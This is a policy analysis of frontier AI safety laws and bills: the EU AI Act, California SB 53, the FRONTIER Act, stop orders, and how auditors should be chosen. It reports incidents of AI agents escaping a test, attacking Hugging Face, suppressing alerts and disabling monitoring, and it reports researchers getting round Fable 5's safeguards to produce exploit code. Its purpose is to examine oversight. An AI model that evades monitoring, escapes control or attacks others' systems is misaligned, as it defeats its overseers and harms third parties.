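Most of the duties that legislators have enacted or proposed for frontier developers fall into seven types. From weakest to strongest, a developer may have to publish a safety plan, report incidents, submit to an audit, meet a government standard, get permission before releasing a model, stop when an official orders it to, or refrain from building the system.

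Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help a novice make a pathogen. If the developer only has to publish a plan, it explains how it tests for this ability and then decides for itself whether to release the model. A duty to report incidents applies only after something goes wrong. An auditor might discover that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. Under a government standard, an official decides which tests and safeguards are good enough. If the developer needs permission, it must wait for the official's approval. If the official can only order a stop, the developer can release the model unless the order comes in time. A ban would have applied earlier, before the developer had a model to test.

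The ranking is rough, because a stop order can restrict a developer more than a refusal of permission does. It can also halt training or withdraw a model that customers already use. But a permission rule protects better against irreversible harm, because the release has to wait if an official is slow or unsure.

The table compares the four laws with two of the more detailed bills in Congress.

| Measure | Who it covers | Strongest duty | Who enforces it | Penalty | Status |
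|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Reduce systemic risk; stop on order | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a plan; report incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
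| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Publish and follow a plan; report incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Submit to an annual audit | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
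| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties as revenue and spending rise | Stop on order | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying a stop order | In House committees |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Undergo government evaluation before release | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Introduced in 2025 |

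### The European law

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of the laws now in force. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks the model could pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Article 93 lets the Commission demand further safeguards, or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. No other regulator in the table can yet order a developer to stop offering a model.

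The Act sets no limit on acceptable risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which each must define and justify the level of risk it will accept, though the Commission can disagree. A recall would not work for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that this excludes a model it uses only in its own laboratory, where last summer's incidents began.

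For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. In the earlier example of two competing developers, only a fine above $10 billion made waiting the better choice for each. The power to withdraw a model may therefore deter a developer more than the fine, since withdrawal takes away the profit from releasing early.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 set the pattern for New York and Illinois. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and protects unreleased model weights.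 It must also cover models that bypass oversight during internal use.

By the time of a release, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, or punish employees who report serious dangers.

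This partly turns a voluntary safety framework into a legal duty. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can make significant changes to the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer could report that its model posed a catastrophic risk and release it anyway, if its framework allowed this. The legislators knew they were stopping short of a safety standard. Their stated aim was more transparency, and they wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

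An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but CalMatters' *SB 53* shows that the final law dropped them. Illinois has now adopted the idea in SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers' duty to have a framework under the Illinois law also begins only in 2028, a year after the law takes effect, although California already requires one from the same companies.

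The Illinois audit checks whether a developer did what it promised, such as running a particular test, so a developer with weak promises could pass. Illinois will also require faster incident reports than California, where a developer normally has 15 days. The Illinois deadline is 72 hours, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

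New York's RAISE Act adds registration and, like the Illinois law, requires large developers to make disclosures to the state, name people responsible for them, and help pay for the system, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither New York nor California requires an independent audit. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the safety duties, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A person who thinks a developer has violated its framework can complain to the state but can't sue under these provisions.

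### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would impose every duty in the ranking except a permission requirement and a ban. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would sort developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical incidents.

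A developer would count as "large" if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It would then need an annual compliance audit and a framework that meets minimum requirements set by a new official in the Commerce Department. These rules would cover a company that spends heavily on AI before it has much revenue, and that escapes the heavier state duties because its revenue is under $500 million.

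The "very large" tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company of this size would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The organisation would assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, which a compliance auditor would not do. If it recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. The government would receive both the organisation's findings and its opinion of the response. A poor assessment would not itself block a model, because the power to do that is in a separate section on emergency orders.

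For this assessment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. In the earlier example with a loss of 150, releasing the model immediately had expected benefits of 18 and an expected loss of 15, so it would meet this standard even though testing first was worth more. The bill could prevent this by requiring the assessor to consider whether the developer had a better alternative, including a short delay.

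### Other federal proposals

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before releasing a model. They would have to hand over whatever the evaluators needed, including the model's code and weights. A developer that cooperated fully would meet this requirement even if the results were alarming, so it is weaker than a rule requiring government permission, though the government would know about the danger before release.

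A duty of care would go further than disclosure without prescribing particular tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a requirement that developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests, which would largely determine how strict the duty was.

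Anthropic's draft bill also includes a power to halt a model, but the government would first have to persuade a federal judge to use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could issue the order first and defend it afterwards. A judge is better protected from political pressure than a member of the president's cabinet, but would have to assess a technical danger quickly while the company opposing the request held most of the evidence. A temporary order while the judge considered the case would reduce this problem.

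Senators Maria Cantwell and Mark Warner have offered outlines for legislation. Cantwell's could matter more now because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and her party takes control of the Senate in January. The ban on superintelligence promoted by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose the strongest duty. It would not depend on testing a finished system, which would help if the system could defeat the tests. But officials would have to decide during development whether a project was likely to produce superintelligence, and a mistake could stop a useful system that posed no such danger.

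None of these federal proposals was law at the beginning of December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a possible December floor vote on a combined package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

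Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Thune and Cruz will also lose control of the Senate's agenda. The next Congress is therefore more likely to start from the Democrats' versions, although President Trump could veto whatever it passes.

### Is disclosure enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation rightly objects that none of the American laws requires adequate safety practices. They require a developer to say what it will do and then do it. Europe's duty to reduce systemic risk is stronger but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. The duty of care under discussion in the Senate might meet the objection, depending on its wording. So the binding rules mostly concern documents, and developers still make the decisions that matter for pathogen risk.

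The best reply is that a government needs the documents before it can write good standards. California's legislators wanted to follow the progress of frontier research and learn about serious risks early. If five developers publish how they test whether their models can help users work with pathogens, an agency can compare their methods and require the best one. Incident reports can show which safeguards fail repeatedly. A standard written without this knowledge might require expensive tests that measure the wrong thing, and companies would have a legal reason to keep running them. Disclosure also helps the market layer, since insurers and customers can read the same reports.

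This reply is persuasive if the reports contain the failures a regulator needs to learn from, but California's SB 53 leaves many of them out. It makes a model's escape from control, or the theft of its weights, reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. For irreversible risks, the most useful reports would be about near misses, because a regulator that waits for the catastrophe learns too late to prevent it. The FRONTIER Act would count loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights even when nobody was hurt. An early text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have counted certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under either definition, developers would face little more than some extra paperwork and embarrassment.

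The public will also see less than the government does. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports, but only with anonymised, combined information, according to the provision reproduced by Counsel Stack. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of a security flaw could help an attacker, but combined information will do little to help customers compare developers.

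Disclosure can lead to standards only if someone later has the power and the will to impose them. California's law sets no timetable for imposing standards. A legislature could set one in advance, for example by requiring an agency to propose a test of how much AI models help people work with pathogens after two years of reports. That would give the agency time to learn without making standards depend entirely on a future vote.

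### When is a catastrophe imminent?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The order would normally also cover versions made by modifying the model's weights, so a developer could not avoid it by retraining the model slightly.

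The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of a catastrophic risk, which uses the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds as Anthropic's draft, requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the bill could let the secretary stop a model that already had a dangerous ability, even if nobody was likely to use that ability for years, because the risk would already be present. But a court might object that this reading leaves the word "imminent" with almost no effect, and might require evidence that a catastrophe was close.

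The narrower reading would be a serious problem for preventing irreversible harm. Suppose the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic is 1%, and publishing a model's weights would raise it permanently to 2%. The extra risk in any one month would be about 1 in 1,200, so the secretary could hardly call a pandemic impending. Over 20 years, though, the chance of at least one such pandemic would rise from about 18% to about 33%. If the secretary could act only once someone was preparing an attack, the weights would already be public and impossible to recall.

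Information might also reach the government too late. An independent verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, which might be fast enough for a model still inside the company. But only very large developers would have such an organisation. A smaller developer could publish its report on a new model at the moment of release, and if it also published the weights then, the government might not learn of the danger until copies were already spreading.

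There are good reasons to require more than a foreseeable risk. Almost any powerful model would fail a looser test, so a secretary could use one to suspend a company's product for political reasons. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which could prevent a repeat of the informal pressure the administration put on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. The time limits partly address the concern that emergency powers become permanent, but letting an order expire does not remove a danger such as help with pathogens.

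A better test would be based on when the last chance to prevent the harm will pass. After release, a company can still correct a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but if a model could help make a pathogen, the last chance may pass when the developer publishes the weights. The secretary would still need evidence of a material risk, so this test would not permit an order against every powerful model. Amodei's November principles avoid the imminence problem by basing the power to block a model on whether its safeguards are adequate. This is closer to what irreversible risks require, but it gives officials more discretion and depends heavily on how well models are tested.

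### Did the laws apply to the incidents of 2026?

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. But the attack does not clearly meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody has reported a death or bodily injury, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. The attack could still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. California could argue that some of the agents' conduct fits this description. OpenAI could reply that escaping from a badly secured test is different from deceiving the people who run it.

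A later discovery may fit the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would address the Hugging Face attack much more directly than a duty to publish a framework. It would also make OpenAI's competitors spend money on a precaution OpenAI has already adopted.

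The strongest enforcement so far has come under older, general laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September, and a subpoena followed around the end of that month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

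The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither is a direct claim under SB 53, but the unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support that claim. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A regulator would want to study failures like these, though they weren't necessarily attacks, and the public learned the number through an investigation.

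The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The court could instead count violations another way, such as by each misleading statement to users. Either way, the more important request is for an order making OpenAI change how it develops and tests models. The state also wants the company to give up any profit from the alleged misconduct, which could be worth far more than the fines.

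According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The company also points to its reports on the incident and its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. Similar accidents at other companies do not excuse OpenAI if it was careless, but they support the case for a rule that covers all the companies. A court order against OpenAI would leave Anthropic and Google free to use the same test environment.

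Florida's attorney general has sought a temporary court order that would work more like a licence, stopping OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Courts can therefore impose some forward-looking duties without a new AI statute. But California did not sue until four months after the Hugging Face attack. That delay is acceptable when engineers can repair the damage. If the harm had been a pandemic, a court could have prevented little of it by then.

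### Who should make the rules?

The preemption dispute is over whether federal law should displace the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that this effort had stalled in the courts by June.

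The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published that month would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. The FRONTIER Act, which they developed from part of this draft, has a narrower clause that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. General laws would still apply, so the act would not obviously end California's nuisance case against OpenAI.

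The case for one national rule is that developers sell the same model in every state. If 50 states each required a different audit, a company could spend more on satisfying auditors than on making the model safe. Catastrophic risks also cross state borders, and the federal government knows more about foreign attackers and biological weapons than a state does. California accepts part of this argument within its own borders, since SB 53 prevents cities and counties from adopting separate rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

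So far, however, the three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, which weakens the complaint about conflicting rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they cover all developers whose models people in those states can use, wherever they are based, which means almost every major developer. Three legislatures are therefore in effect regulating the industry for the whole country, which voters in the other 47 states might reasonably dislike.

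Opponents worry that Congress will remove state protections without providing better ones. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bonta has opposed each federal attempt at preemption, although the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that he and attorneys general from both parties have urged Congress to regulate large AI models. These positions are consistent if the federal law lets states add to it. Illinois built on California's law in this way by adding the audits that California had dropped, and other states can now see whether those audits work.

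Trahan's reworked bill would set a federal minimum by displacing only state laws that are less strict. Developers could still face 50 different sets of additional rules. SB 53 offers a way to reduce the duplication by allowing California to accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. The same method could work for audits, though someone would have to decide whether two audits were equivalent.

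The harm from preemption depends on what rules the states might otherwise pass later. On paper, the FRONTIER Act is stronger than any of the three state laws, because none of them lets a regulator stop a model. Replacing them with the act could be an improvement today. But the bill lets the Commerce Department raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds, not lower them. If better algorithms allowed a small developer to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the department could not bring that developer under the act, and a state could not impose its own reporting or audit rules. Only Congress could extend the act to that developer, and it has not yet passed a law on frontier AI safety.

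## Can a government run the binding layer well?

Even a well-drafted law depends on the officials who apply it. They may understand a model less well than its developer does, or finish reviewing it after the technology has advanced. They may block useful models for fear of blame, defer to the companies they supervise, or use their powers against a company the government dislikes. Other licensed industries have had these problems for decades, and some of the problems are worse under a broad set of rules than under a narrow one.

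### Ignorance and delay

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's model for AI testing, can't check every part of a new aircraft itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA about flight-control software that could force the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor failed.

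A frontier developer would have a similar advantage over any regulator, so this objection counts against even a narrow binding layer. But it doesn't clearly favour the alternatives. A jury would know less than an agency, and OpenAI itself underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face. An agency can also compare several developers' private test results, which a developer usually can't. Evaluators with the same access as employees would narrow the gap, but they would still have to know where to look.

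Nuclear licensing shows how far a regulator can fall behind. NuScale, an American company, applied at the end of 2016 to have a small reactor design certified, after spending, by its own account, more than $500 million preparing the application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the design in January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to build a version that produced 77 megawatts instead of 50, and it had to apply again. The second review took less than two and a half years, so regulators can speed up as they gain experience. But even that review took much longer than the seven months in which OpenAI's models went from High to Critical hacking ability.

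A review lasting years would in practice ban frontier models. A shorter review could be worth its cost if it covered few of them. Suppose 15 models a year cross the proxy threshold, one in ten is dangerous, and each dangerous model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Tests that catch 90% of the dangerous models would prevent $135 billion of expected harm a year. If a six-month review costs society $3 billion per model in lost benefits, the reviews would cost $45 billion a year. Now suppose the legislature lowers the threshold and adds 135 safe models, and delaying each of these for six months costs $1 billion. The reviews would then cost $180 billion a year and prevent no more harm than before. Delay is therefore mainly an objection to a broad binding layer, provided that the agency finishes its reviews within months.

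### Caution and capture

An official who approves a deadly drug can expect an inquiry, but patients who die waiting for a good drug are hard to identify, and their families rarely blame the agency. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He blamed the law for nearly all of the drop, which is probably too harsh, since the number also fell in other countries and some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

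Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculate how strict drug trials should be for different diseases. The conventional standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. They find that the best figure is at least 23.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments. For prostate cancer it is no more than 1.5%, so the conventional standard is too lax.

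The same reasoning applies to AI. If a model might help someone make a pathogen, a strong bias towards caution is reasonable, because a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. An agency that was equally cautious about a medical chatbot would deprive patients of its benefits to prevent harms that courts and doctors could mostly deal with. Excess caution is therefore another objection to a broad binding layer, and it could also become a problem for a narrow one if officials kept adding risks to their list.

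Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, is a separate risk. In 2008, the Japanese utility Tepco calculated that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's design assumed 5.7 metres. Tepco gave the regulator the new figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which reported to Japan's parliament, blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

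The FRONTIER Act would similarly put its AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. A narrow binding layer may even make capture more likely. The agency would supervise only a handful of companies, so it would have to recruit many of its experts from them, and its staff could hope to work for them later at much higher salaries. Two of those companies have already published proposals for the rules, so some of their influence would predate the agency.

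### The June suspension

In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

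The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed the technique could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks also said that the government had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

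Commerce relied on export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. It can immediately impose a control on a single company through an "is informed" letter, and has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

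The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners in general. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither clearly covers someone who types a question and reads the answer, because that person never receives the model's weights or code. The government could argue that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers and so acquire some of the technology. But the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

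Commerce lifted the order a week later, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It had also made promises to the government, including a promise to work with officials on the release of future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. This sounds like licensing, although no statute had created a licence for AI models.

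A legislature can't prevent the abuse of a stop power just by declining to create one. Officials used existing law, which required them to sort users by nationality instead of danger. The order let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. The motive was also unclear. Some observers suspected a political grudge, because Commerce did not restrict comparable models from other companies and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. But the Amazon report was real, and the government's quick settlement with Anthropic is some evidence against a grudge.

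Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have had to identify a possible catastrophe, describe what made it imminent, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. If Anthropic's account is right, a few flaws that older models could also find would hardly have qualified as an imminent catastrophe.

But the protections against a bad order are weaker than they look. The House text of the bill would let the secretary issue a provisional order without notice if he decided the danger was too close. Until he issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order can last 45 days, longer than the whole June suspension. If the secretary then let the order lapse, a court might never review his evidence. Congress could fix this by letting a judge examine a provisional order within a week or so while it stayed in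 force. Any binding layer with a stop power needs this kind of protection, because an official can exaggerate a risk even when the list of risks is narrow.

### Private regulators under public licence

Some of these objections apply mainly to a single agency that writes the rules, does the tests and makes the decisions. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes dividing this work between the government and private companies. The government would choose the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would set detailed requirements and monitor the developer. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper or less intrusive methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licence of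 any that missed the target.

Competing private regulators could work well for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes. But a year without a man-made pandemic is almost no evidence that a private regulator was strict enough. Developers would see a regulator's price and the trouble it caused them, but nobody could see how good it was, so competition might favour the most lenient regulators. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

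Ball's scheme differs mainly in being voluntary. Developers that joined and passed their private regulator's audits would get a safe harbour from tort claims over what their users did. The public body that licensed the private regulators would review them periodically. If it withdrew a regulator's licence for negligence, every developer certified by that regulator would lose the safe harbour, so careful developers would have a reason to avoid lax regulators.

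Ball's scheme is weak against irreversible risks because developers don't have to join. A developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless won't place much value on protection from lawsuits, and the winner's curse makes this developer the most likely to release a dangerous model. The scheme could still suit the market layer, depending on whether the safe harbour makes the developers that join less careful.

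The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to undergo private verification. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and have its methods approved. It would lose the licence if those methods became obsolete, or if a model it had assessed proved not safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time. A supporter writing in Policy Gradients likes that the bill doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, another supporter, wants competing verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

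The threat of losing its licence after a catastrophe does little to deter a verifier from leniency if catastrophes are rare. Suppose the licence is worth $100 million to the verifier, and a lenient report would keep a client that brings in $5 million in profit. If leniency has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe that reveals it, the expected penalty is only $100,000. Lawsuits would add little, because the bill makes verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. If the government instead repeated one in five assessments and detected leniency half the time, the expected penalty would be $10 million, twice the profit from keeping the client. The bill lets officials order repeat assessments but doesn't require any.

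Licensed verifiers therefore help most with the objections to a single agency, because they can pay higher salaries and change a test without waiting for a new regulation. They help less with the objections that apply to any binding layer, since a developer can also hide information from a verifier and has as much reason to win a verifier's favour as an official's.

### California's new auditors

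California enacted part of this idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes SB 813 as a framework for auditing AI systems' compliance with state law, and AB 1405 as a registry of auditors with standards for their independence. That headline is misleading because neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) points out. Under one of the laws, though, an audit can help reduce a company's liability, which gives companies a reason to buy one.

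From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws will have to register. Auditors may not take a job if a financial or business interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject while working at the client in the previous 12 months. The laws also create a voluntary state credential for independent verification organisations.

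On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier developers and of a "kill switch" that the government would verify. Virginia is considering part of the same system. The General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due by 1 November, of whether the state should adopt and license independent verifiers.

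### Who should choose the auditor?

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The state already required many plants to have an approved auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

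The researchers studied 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers later repeated the measurements at some of the plants, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

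Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors had invented or adjusted them. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from the rules rather than the choice of auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, we can't tell how much each one contributed.

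| System | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | How does pay depend on the work? | Does anyone repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Plant and auditor agree a fee | Not routinely |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | A central pool | Fixed fee, plus a reward for accuracy in the second year | Yes, for a random sample |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | The developer | The developer | It may not depend on the result | No requirement |
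| FRONTIER Act, verifier | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Presumably the developer | No specific rule | If officials order it |

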